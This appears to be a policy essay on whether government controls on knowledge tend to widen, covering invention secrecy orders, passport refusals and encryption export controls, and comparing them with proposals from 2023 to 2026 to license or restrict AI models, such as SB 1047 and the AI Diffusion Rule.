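The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made a wartime power permanent. During both world wars, the Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. It cancelled more than 6,500 of these orders after 1945, but Cold War worries soon led it to issue new ones, and nearly 2,400 were in force by 1951. The coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended them automatically. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) recounts that Congress passed the Act with that deadline in mind.

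Under the Act, Patent Office staff screen every application and send the sensitive ones to a defence agency. If the agency's head thinks publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. A Federal Register notice restated this duty in April 2026. The inventor receives no patent while the order lasts and risks a fine or prison for describing the invention to anyone. A 1971 list of the subjects that trigger a review included solar generators and inflatable boats, but the current list is secret.

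Under the Act, a peacetime secrecy order lapses unless the government renews it each year, which is close to a sunset clause. But the national emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 suspended this requirement for almost three decades, so it took effect only in 1979. Even now, the agency that wanted the secrecy also decides whether to continue it, and inventors can hardly contest the decision when they don't know why officials picked their application. Nestor notes that people rarely challenge the orders in court.

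The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that obtains the figures from the Patent Office, reports that 4,942 secrecy orders were in force at the end of the 2006 fiscal year. The latest official count in its *Invention Secrecy Activity* is 6,471, for the end of September 2024. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gives 6,543 for the following year.

That is about 2.7 times the 1951 figure, but annual patent applications have grown roughly tenfold since then, so secrecy orders now cover a smaller share of inventions. Most orders cover work that the government did or paid for. Agencies imposed 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, up from 45 in 2020, but none applied to a private inventor. In 1991, private inventors received 506 of the 774 new orders. Agencies' use of this power over private research seems to have grown for some decades and then shrunk, though no court or legislature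 cut it back.

### Scientists who wanted to leave

Secrecy rules for documents don't stop scientists from taking what they know abroad. In the early Cold War the State Department refused passports to people it suspected of Communist sympathies. It refused one to the chemist Linus Pauling, who missed a London meeting on protein structure in 1952 as a result. Passport controls had begun as a wartime measure, but a 1952 statute let the president forbid Americans to leave without a passport during a national emergency as well. Truman relied on the emergency he had declared in 1950, which also kept patent secrecy orders in force.

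The Supreme Court stopped the political refusals in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). The painter Rockwell Kent had declined to swear an affidavit about whether he had ever been a Communist. The justices held, five to four, that the freedom to travel is part of the liberty the Fifth Amendment protects, and that Congress had not authorised the Secretary of State to refuse passports because of a person's beliefs or associations.

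The ruling rested on a gap in the statute that Congress could have filled. Eisenhower asked Congress to do so within weeks, but it did not. A separate 1950 law denied passports to members of registered Communist organisations, and the Court struck down that ban in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964). The government kept a narrower power, and in *Haig v. Agee* (1981) the Court let it revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents. The political refusals lasted about ten years, and longer for the people who had to wait for *Aptheker*.

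Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 officials accused him of having been a Communist and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, customs officers seized his papers and immigration officers locked him up for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but also forbade him to leave, and for five years he lived under restrictions in the Los Angeles area. He left in September 1955, after American and Chinese diplomats negotiated over citizens held in each other's countries, and later led China's missile programme.

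Critics of controls on scientists often cite Qian as proof that such controls backfire. He had applied for American citizenship in 1949, so he might well have stayed if officials had left him alone. But a defender of the detention could say that it delayed a gifted weapons designer by five years, and we can't know which effect was larger. The episode is weak evidence of a slippery slope, because it involved one man and led to no general rule. It does show that officials who lacked a law against taking knowledge abroad could combine immigration and customs powers to serve the same purpose.

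In the early 1980s the worry shifted to unclassified university research, which Soviet scientists could read in journals or hear at conferences. In August 1982 the Defense Department objected to material due to be presented at an optics conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew about a hundred papers. Universities protested, and a National Academy of Sciences panel advised the government to leave most academic research open and tightly control the few areas that needed it.

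President Reagan largely accepted this advice in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which he signed in September 1985. Under the directive, fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, stays unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security requires control, agencies must classify the work, so they have to decide in advance what is secret instead of discouraging publication case by case. This reversal took only three years and did not require a court ruling. A directive is less secure than a ruling because any president can withdraw it, but the Bush administration reaffirmed NSDD-189 in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. The directive also exempts restrictions imposed by statute, which leaves room for export controls, including the deemed-export rules that now affect AI laboratories.

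### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had dominated the field for most of its history, but from the 1970s mathematicians and companies were also doing important work. The State Department kept encryption products on its munitions list, alongside weapons, so exporting them required a licence. Officials had a serious concern, because good encryption in the hands of armies, terrorists or drug smugglers would make it much harder for American intelligence agencies to read foreign messages.

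The control soon reached academic work. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, warned a professional society of engineers by letter that publishing papers on encryption could violate the arms-export rules. After an outcry, the NSA settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent it their papers before publication. The system lasted about ten years and broke down as the field grew.

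In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Copies reached the internet and quickly spread abroad. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, stated under oath that he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the export rules.

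Companies faced a different restriction: from 1992 they could export mass-market programs from America fairly easily only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key is one of about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and every extra bit doubles the number an eavesdropper must try. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found a 40-bit key in eight days by using idle computers. At that pace a 56-bit key would have taken about 1,400 years, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found one in less than three days with a purpose-built machine.

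Officials responded by raising the limit. From the start of 1997 they allowed 56-bit exports if the company promised to build in key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain the key, and at the end of 1998 they dropped that condition. They loosened the rule because faster computers had made the permitted products useless and their makers were losing sales to foreign rivals. Critics of AI licensing fear a change in the other direction, in which an agency would keep lowering its compute threshold to cover more models.

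### The 1996 transfer

In December 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. For a software company this looked like progress, since its product no longer counted as a weapon. For a researcher who wanted to post code online it changed very little. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out how the new rules worked:

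- Posting encryption software on a website counted as exporting it, unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it.
- Other software was exempt if it was publicly available or came from fundamental research. Encryption software was not.
- Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests.
- They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline at all. No court could review the final decision.

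The second of these is the most troubling for anyone who relies on exemptions. The government had promised in 1985 to leave fundamental research alone, and had written exemptions for it into the export rules. In 1996 it kept the exemptions but made them unavailable for the kind of software it most wanted to control.

The rules also let a programmer freely export encryption code in a printed book but required a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk. In 1997 PGP's supporters shipped more than 6,000 printed pages of its source code to Europe, where volunteers scanned them back into a computer. The government had foreseen this and reserved the right to restrict print that a machine could easily scan. The loophole created pressure for a broader rule requiring licences for books, much as Volokh's account would predict, but officials never adopted one.

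Critics had warned that export controls on encryption would lead to domestic ones, and some politicians did try to extend the controls to Americans' use of encryption at home. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would have banned the domestic sale of encryption products unless the authorities could get immediate access to the readable text. Another House committee rejected a similar proposal that month, and neither became law.

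### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a scientific paper, in source code and in English instructions that closely followed the code, then asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. The department said he needed one for all three. He sued in February 1995. That June the department conceded that he could publish the paper, but it still treated the code and the English instructions as munitions.

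Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. That December she held that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's version, though she suspended her order while the government appealed.

A Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her, two to one, in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that programmers read source code and use it to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations. She found that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over who could publish. She required that any licensing of expression restrain it only briefly, allow a quick appeal to a judge and place the burden of proof on the censor, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press in *Federal appeals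 court strikes down encryption policy*. The Supreme Court had set these conditions for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, which therefore no longer binds any court. The government then changed the rules, and the larger group never heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court returned the case to Judge Patel in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in July 2003 she ruled that he lacked standing, meaning that the rules no longer affected him enough for him to sue.

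Junger taught a course on computers and the law, and he worried that the export rules might stop him from admitting foreign students, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. He sued in August 1996 and lost in July 1998, when a district judge held that computer code is more functional than expressive, as the ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* reported. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, unanimously reversed the decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

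That opinion still stands, but it did not strike down the export rules. The judges sent the case back to the lower court to consider Junger's claims in light of the government's amendments to the rules. They also said that what a program can do matters when a court weighs the government's interest in regulating it. Neither lawsuit produced a lasting appellate ruling that licensing the publication of code is unconstitutional.

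### The relaxation of 2000

The amended rules, which took effect in January 2000, let companies sell encryption products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a single technical review. People no longer needed a licence to post publicly available source code online, but they had to tell the government where it was.

Commercial pressure would probably have forced the government to loosen the encryption controls eventually, even without Bernstein's lawsuit. Software companies had lobbied against the controls for years, online shopping needed strong encryption, and foreign products were widely available. The government announced the change four months after Bernstein won in the appeals court, and it may have done so partly to avoid a worse defeat before the larger group of judges. The new rules came 23 years after the NSA employee's letter of 1977 and five years after Bernstein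 sued.

### How the six cases compare

| Power | What it first covered | Did it widen? | What checked it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic secrecy | Nearly all nuclear information, from 1946 | Slightly, in 1980 and 1981 | Industry and the 1954 Act | 8 years, and only in part |
| Invention secrecy | Patent applications in wartime | Yes, to peacetime | Nothing yet | More than 70 years so far |
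| Passport refusals | Travel in wartime | Yes, to political beliefs | The Supreme Court | About 10 years |
| Qian's detention | One scientist | No | Diplomacy | 5 years |
| Limits on unclassified research | Some conference papers | No | A presidential directive | 3 years |
| Encryption controls | Military code equipment | Yes, to software and websites | Companies, with help from lawsuits | 23 years |

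Three of the six powers clearly widened. In two of those, passports and inventions, a wartime measure lasted into peacetime partly because nobody ended the emergency declaration that supported both. This suggests that anyone drafting an emergency power over AI should consider how the emergency ends at least as carefully as which models the power covers.

Pressure from industry also seems to have done more than court rulings to loosen controls. Congress loosened atomic secrecy when companies wanted to build reactors, and officials relaxed the encryption rules when software companies were losing sales abroad. Private inventors under secrecy orders are few, scattered and forbidden to explain their complaint, and they have never won a general reform. If that pattern holds for AI, the outcome would depend on whether the biggest developers see a licence as a burden or as protection from competitors.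 Six cases can't establish such a pattern, and passports are an exception.

These cases also cannot be used to estimate how often narrow powers grow. They are famous because people fought over them, whereas nobody has a reason to write the history of a rule that stayed narrow for fifty years. If the government held sixty comparable powers in this period and only these three widened, the true rate would be 5%, not the 50% that the table suggests. The sample is also biased toward undercounting growth, because secrecy can hide it and people who quietly gave up a research topic filed no lawsuits.

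The benefits are equally hard to measure. The graphite measurement is a rare case in which historians know what a rival lacked. If secrecy orders or encryption controls prevented a disaster, the evidence may still be classified. A history based on court cases will therefore tend to cover the burdens on people who sued and leave out most of the controls' benefits.

### Whether model weights resemble encryption code

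Opponents of restrictions on open-weight models often say that the government already lost this argument in the 1990s. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein disputed the comparison in a 2024 article for *Lawfare*, a national-security publication, arguing that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Bernstein's code won protection because a programmer could read it and learn an idea from it, which no one can do with a model's weights. Even Fletcher's opinion did not treat all software as expression.

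Defenders of open weights answer that researchers do learn from weights by examining and altering them, and that publishing weights is a normal way to share scientific results. Anyone designing a restriction would need to consider how courts should settle that question. The two technologies also differ in ways unrelated to free speech.

The mathematics of encryption was in textbooks, and a capable programmer anywhere could turn it into a working product, so export controls could only delay the spread of encryption. Far fewer people could replace a frontier model that its developer withheld, because these models cost so much to develop. Printing the weights would not be a practical way around the rules either, since a model with a trillion weights would fill 200 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page. A restriction on weights might therefore hold better than the encryption controls did.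 That strengthens the case for a restriction if the danger is real, but it also means that a mistaken one would be harder to escape.

The harms also differ. Strong encryption mostly protected its users, though it also stopped the government from collecting some intelligence. Banks, shops and government agencies turned out to need the same protection, so the controls were weakening the security of the country that imposed them. Open-weight models may also be valuable for defence, for instance by helping small organisations find flaws in their own software. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is closer to Morland's article than to Snuffle, and the judge in the Morland case sided with the government.

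## The first proposals to license AI models, 2023 and 2024

Encryption controls grew out of an existing power over exports, but in May 2023 no American agency was licensing AI models. That month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate to create an agency that would. Over the next sixteen months, senators, researchers and California legislators drafted several proposals, none of which became law. The proposals differed widely on which models to cover and who could later change that coverage.

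### Altman's testimony

According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. A model would have to pass tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would check the results.

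Altman wanted to require licences only for future models much more powerful than those of the day. He wanted the burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and a few other leaders, and to spare startups, academic researchers and open-source developers. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to draw the line, Altman said a threshold based on the amount of computation would be easiest, and that it "could go up or down" as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and suggested covering models that can help create new biological agents or influence what people believe or how they behave. The biological test would cover few models, but the test for influence could cover almost every chatbot if influencing one person's beliefs were enough.

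The other witnesses proposed different rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wanted a safety review before any widespread deployment, like the one for new medicines, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued against a new agency. She wanted rules for risky uses of AI, such as those in elections, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

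Altman later dropped the idea. Fortune (2025) called his Senate testimony in May 2025 "worlds away" from what he said in 2023. He praised American entrepreneurship and urged senators to stick with what had worked and "not make a silly mistake".

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the hearing, published a short framework for a law in September 2023. The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (AGORA, 2023) would require companies to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules.

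This licence would have covered general-purpose models like GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, and any model used in a high-risk situation, such as facial recognition. That is much broader than what Altman had described four months earlier. No narrow law came first, so this was not a slippery slope. But someone who supported "licensing" after hearing Altman might have ended up with a rule for face-matching software far less advanced than frontier models.

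Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but he and Hawley did not introduce a bill until September 2025. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would bar companies from deploying advanced models unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell also planned a licensing bill, according to IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems*, but the bill they introduced in April 2024 relied on voluntary standards.

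### A conditional case for licensing

The fullest early case for regulating frontier models came in July 2023 from researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities and policy institutes. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed three building blocks:

- a process for writing and updating safety standards, with experts from outside the industry taking part;
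- registration and reporting, so that regulators can see what companies are developing;
- ways of making companies comply, which could range from voluntary certification to fines or licences.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) argued that governments could start on standards and reporting at once, but that licences were justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

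Anderljung and colleagues favoured requiring a licence to deploy models, and perhaps another to develop them, if models became dangerous enough. They pointed out that developers of experimental aircraft need a special certificate for test flights, and that most American laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government.

Anderljung and colleagues also described "regulatory creep", the danger that critics of licensing fear most. An expert regulator with a list of "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" might define them more broadly over time. They suggested that legislators could restrain the regulator by specifying in law what it must consider, such as how much more harm people could do with a model than without it. They admitted that such estimates would be extremely difficult and contentious. They also wanted clear exemptions for small and academic developers.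 In their example, a model of uncertain risk could lose its extra restrictions after about 12 months without evidence of severe danger.

They acknowledged that narrow political interests, or a corrupt or authoritarian government, could misuse control over AI development, but they left it to others to work out what checks would prevent this.

### What existing law allowed

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how much of a licensing regime for frontier AI a president could set up without Congress. It separates three things a government might control: the hardware for making frontier models, the creation of the models and their dissemination. It concludes that existing law could not support a full regime covering all three, and that presidents should almost never set up such an important licensing programme without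 Congress.

Researchers rated fifteen legal authorities and found export rules the most likely to see further use. The government applied those rules to AI models in June 2026. The researchers also described the Defense Production Act, whose scope has grown over time. Congress passed it during the Korean War to secure military production, then repeatedly widened its definition of "national defense". Governments have since used it to supply natural gas to California during an electricity crisis and to order face masks and ventilators during the covid pandemic.

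President Biden's October 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act for its reporting rules. Critics objected that the Act was about production, not restriction, an argument the researchers considered legally dubious. Congress had deliberately expanded the Act's scope by voting for each wider definition, but the legislators who passed it in 1950 could hardly have expected it to cover companies that train chatbots.

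### Whether a government could enforce a licence

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opposed licensing in an AI Snake Oil article, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They pointed out that malicious developers would not apply for a licence, so a government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs to catch them. Because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, it would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60 days. They thought licensing would gain a few years at most.

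Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, went further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that people worldwide could pool their gaming computers to train a model, so fully enforcing licensing would require surveillance of personal computers. If he was right, licensing would start the kind of enforcement slope that Volokh found with traffic cameras.

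Supporters can answer that a licence need only cover the most powerful current models, which require data centres too large to hide easily. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that this might be more feasible, but still expected it to take extraordinary powers unless every capable developer cooperated. Home computers also exchange data far more slowly than chips in one building, so they are poorly suited to training the largest models. A delay of a few years could be valuable if people used it to repair software or get DNA-synthesis companies to screen their orders. The enforcement objection, though strong against a plan to keep an ability scarce permanently, is therefore weaker against a plan to delay its spread.

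### Concentration and regulatory capture

Narayanan and Kapoor also expected licensing to leave a few companies in control of the best models. If thousands of apps ran on the same model, they would share its security flaws. If many employers used it to screen applicants, the same person might be rejected by all of them. The companies that owned these models would also have great influence over what people could say and what they believed.

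One reply to the concern that licensing favours large companies is that training costs already keep most developers away from the frontier. Altman saw an advantage in this, since a regulator would have fewer companies to watch. Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies for small developers and powers to stop abuses of market dominance. But a licence adds a cost that large companies can bear more easily. If applying cost $5 million, it would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one.

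Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the lobbying for a licence was already a form of it, and that if the companies won, they could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders and gain still more say over policy. Senators had warmed to Altman. Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Howard noted that *Frontier AI Regulation* had many authors with ties to OpenAI and Google, and he feared an undemocratic licensing board with the final say over who may build the most powerful models. Marcus, who supported licensing, warned the Senate of a similar outcome, in which rules do nothing except keep out small companies.

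A company's motives don't determine whether its proposal is good, and Marcus had no frontier model to protect. Anderljung and colleagues worried more that companies could capture an agency once it existed, since an agency without its own experts has to rely on theirs. They suggested making officials wait before taking industry jobs, rotating staff between roles and involving a wide range of groups in rule-making.

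Later events are some evidence against the idea that leading companies were seeking protection from rivals. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, whose duties would have fallen mainly on companies of their size, and by 2025 Altman was no longer asking for a licence. But SB 1047 did not require a licence, so a company could oppose it and still welcome a licensing agency. Nobody could observe whether companies would capture such an agency, because Congress never created one.

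### Unequal access to the strongest models

Howard's main objection was that licensing would give AI companies more access to models than the public would have. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than a computer or a pen, so a regulator that insisted on safety would have to limit the public to a narrow, filtered service on a company's website. People inside the company would still have the full model, which they could study, retrain and use to build a better one.

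Howard expected this advantage to compound until a few groups became more powerful than any state. Ambitious people would then try to steal the models, or seek jobs in the companies that own them and the government departments that control them. He preferred regulating risky uses, requiring disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing dangerous equipment such as machines that print DNA.

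This kind of inequality exists without a licence, because leading companies already keep their best models private for commercial reasons. A licence could reduce it a little by letting outside inspectors see what those companies do. If holding the full model confers so much power, publishing it also gives that power to attackers. Howard trusted the well-meaning majority to use the same models for defence. Such a defence is plausible for software, which its makers can repair quickly, but much less so for a pathogen, which could spread before anyone has a vaccine.

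Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. Anderljung and colleagues had already pointed out that developers use models internally and that thieves may steal them before release. Howard thought society had time to learn, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That figure is hard to defend after the progress of the past three years. His warning about officials is harder to answer, because a government that decides who may hold the strongest models will probably want access to them itself, and none of the proposals of 2023 explained who would control the government's access.

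### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo annual audits and report incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It never required a licence, but its sponsors had to settle the same questions of scope as the drafters of a licensing law, and their answers changed as the bill moved through the legislature. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between early June and late August alone.

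| Version | Models covered | Who could change the line | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Nobody needed to, since the performance test moved with industry benchmarks | A new Frontier Model Division |
| July 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million | The division, from 2027, for the computation but not the dollars | The division, under a new board |
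| August 2024 | The same, plus costly modified versions | An existing state agency, from 2027, with the board's approval | The board alone |

The figure 10²⁶ refers to the number of additions and multiplications a computer performs during training. The February version would have covered a cheap model that matched an expensive one, so coverage could have spread quickly as methods improved. The $100 million condition removed that possibility. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the final version covered someone who modified another developer's model only if they spent at least $10 million on it.

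In April the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) still described a state entity to oversee the development of these models. In August legislators deleted the Frontier Model Division and kept a nine-member board inside the existing Government Operations Agency. They also removed the threat of perjury charges and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) records that the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August.

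Public criticism thus narrowed the bill at nearly every stage. This somewhat reassures supporters of regulation, but slippery-slope arguments mostly concern what happens after a law passes, when fewer people are watching. The final text still let an agency change the computation threshold every year. We can't know how the agency would have used that power, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

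In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the most expensive models, not that it reached too far. He said this could create a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues had cited one such system, a narrow drug-discovery program. When researchers asked it for the most toxic molecules it could find, it produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues proposed separate, targeted rules for narrow systems.

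Newsom also asked whether regulators should look at a system's risks instead of its size. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if companies are allowed to develop powerful systems unsafely, later restrictions on their use will be impossible to enforce. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law by Wiener, SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to disclose their safety practices. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, but a state department can only recommend changes to its definitions, not make them without the legislature.

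### How a fixed line can reach more developers

A number in a statute can cover more people each year without anyone amending it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ operations as one possible line and estimated that this much computation would cost about $100 million or more in 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips improves by about 30% a year. If training costs follow that trend, then *t* years after 2023

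cost of 10²⁶ operations = $100 million ÷ 1.3ᵗ.

| | 2023 | 2026 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10²⁶ operations | $100 million | $46 million | $12 million |
| Operations that $100 million buys | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 8.2 × 10²⁶ |

These figures are rough because chip shortages can keep prices high and some developers use chips more efficiently than others. The 2031 cost would be $23 million if performance per dollar improved by only 20% a year, and $7 million if it improved by 40%.

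In 2023 only a handful of companies could justify spending $100 million to train one model. If the same training run cost $12 million, a group of universities, a mid-sized drug company or a startup with one good funding round could afford it. A licensing office might then have hundreds of applicants instead of ten, even though the law's threshold had not changed. Each applicant would also face a heavier burden, because a $5 million application would cost over 40% as much as the training run.

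Whether this counts as overreach depends on what a model of that size can do in 2031. If it could still help someone make a biological weapon, hundreds of developers would pose that danger, and the rule would cover them as intended. If vaccines and security software had improved enough to make the model harmless, the law would be delaying ordinary work.

SB 1047's $100 million condition would have prevented this kind of growth. A developer who spent $12 million on 10²⁶ operations in 2031 would have been exempt. At that price, the bill would have covered only models trained with about 8 × 10²⁶ operations or more.

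### How capable models can fall below the line

Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because they let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012. At the same rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about a fifteenth as many in 2031. With cheaper chips as well, it would cost about $800,000, and the developer would need no licence.

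Adding a cost threshold widens this gap. By the same arithmetic, a developer who spent just under $100 million in 2031 could train a model that would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations with 2026 methods. The model would be exempt despite being at 120 times the original compute threshold. Language models may not improve as fast as image classifiers did, but even half that gain would exempt models far above the original threshold. Legislators who set a fixed cost threshold to protect small developers may therefore find after a few years that the law no longer covers the models they were worried about.

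Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula tied to standard capability tests, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. A formula gives officials less room to expand their power than an annual decision does, though developers or officials would have a reason to argue over the tests. The group also suggested covering only models that seem likely to outperform those already shown to be safe. This would exempt more models as evidence accumulated, but a regulator could easily misjudge a new design that used less computation more efficiently.

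They also noticed that one developer could publish a model just below the threshold and another could train it further until it crossed. To address this, they considered minimal requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. At a hundredth, the rule would cover open-weight models that cost about $460,000 to train at 2026 prices.

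## Restrictions on open-weight models, 2024 to 2026

While California's legislators were amending SB 1047, federal officials were considering whether to restrict models that anyone can download. They advised against restrictions in 2024, and in January 2025 they exempted published weights from an export rule. The next administration dropped the rule four months later. Some members of Congress wanted much stricter limits.

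### Advice to watch and wait

President Biden's October 2023 executive order asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, for advice on open-weight models. In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the models then available (NTIA 2024). Its *Recommendations* found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

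NTIA wanted officials to choose warning signs for each risk, thresholds at which they should consider acting, and a set of possible responses. These could include requiring a licence before release, allowing the public to use a model only on its developer's servers, or banning public access entirely. The government could also order hosting platforms not to carry restricted weights. NTIA thought such steps "should require significant evidence of risk", and asked officials to consider whether a measure other than restricting the model, such as controlling the physical materials for a weapon, would work better.

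Officials would have to act during what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model can first write working cyberattacks in January and an open-weight model can in July, the runway is six months. A restriction after July would come too late, because nobody could remove the ability from every copy. But NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might not appear until models with the dangerous ability already existed.

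Critics could treat this advice as a list of possible broader rules. Hiring staff to monitor open-weight models would also make a later restriction cheaper to run, just as plain street cameras make wider surveillance cheaper in Volokh's example. But NTIA recommended not restricting current models, and if officials set their thresholds in advance, others can more easily notice later changes.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

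In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the first export control on AI model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, would normally refuse licences for most destinations. Companies based in 18 friendly places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. Customers everywhere could still use the models through an app or an API.

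Published weights needed no licence. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that "for now" the benefits of free publication outweighed the risks. It mentioned small groups that study model safety and small companies that had built some of the best translation apps on open-weight models. People could also train a published model further, within generous limits, without bringing it under the rule.

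Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing a model worse than one available for free. If someone had released an open-weight model that took 5 × 10²⁶ training operations to match, every closed model trained with fewer operations would have become exempt. The threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved, and a Chinese laboratory could have raised it by releasing a better one. Critics of licensing usually fear instead that officials will keep lowering the threshold.

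The exemption for published weights also left a large loophole. A company that could not get a licence to store its closed weights in an Indian data centre could have published them worldwide without one, although few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid a licence application. The exemption applied only "for now", so officials could close the loophole later, as they had in 1996 when they removed encryption from the export exemptions for public software.

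The bureau's treatment of chips is better evidence of a slippery slope. In October 2022 it required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. It added other countries of concern a year later, and in January 2025 the Diffusion Rule extended the requirement to the whole world, with exceptions for low-risk buyers. The bureau said it did this partly because Chinese companies had been using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls. It called its new limits on large clusters of chips "a logical extension" of the earlier ones.

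On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule and told officials not to enforce it. It argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries. The older controls on China remained, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell some of its more powerful chips there. Chip companies had lobbied against the rule, much as software companies had lobbied against encryption controls, but they got the result they wanted far sooner.

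### What Hawley's bill meant for a download

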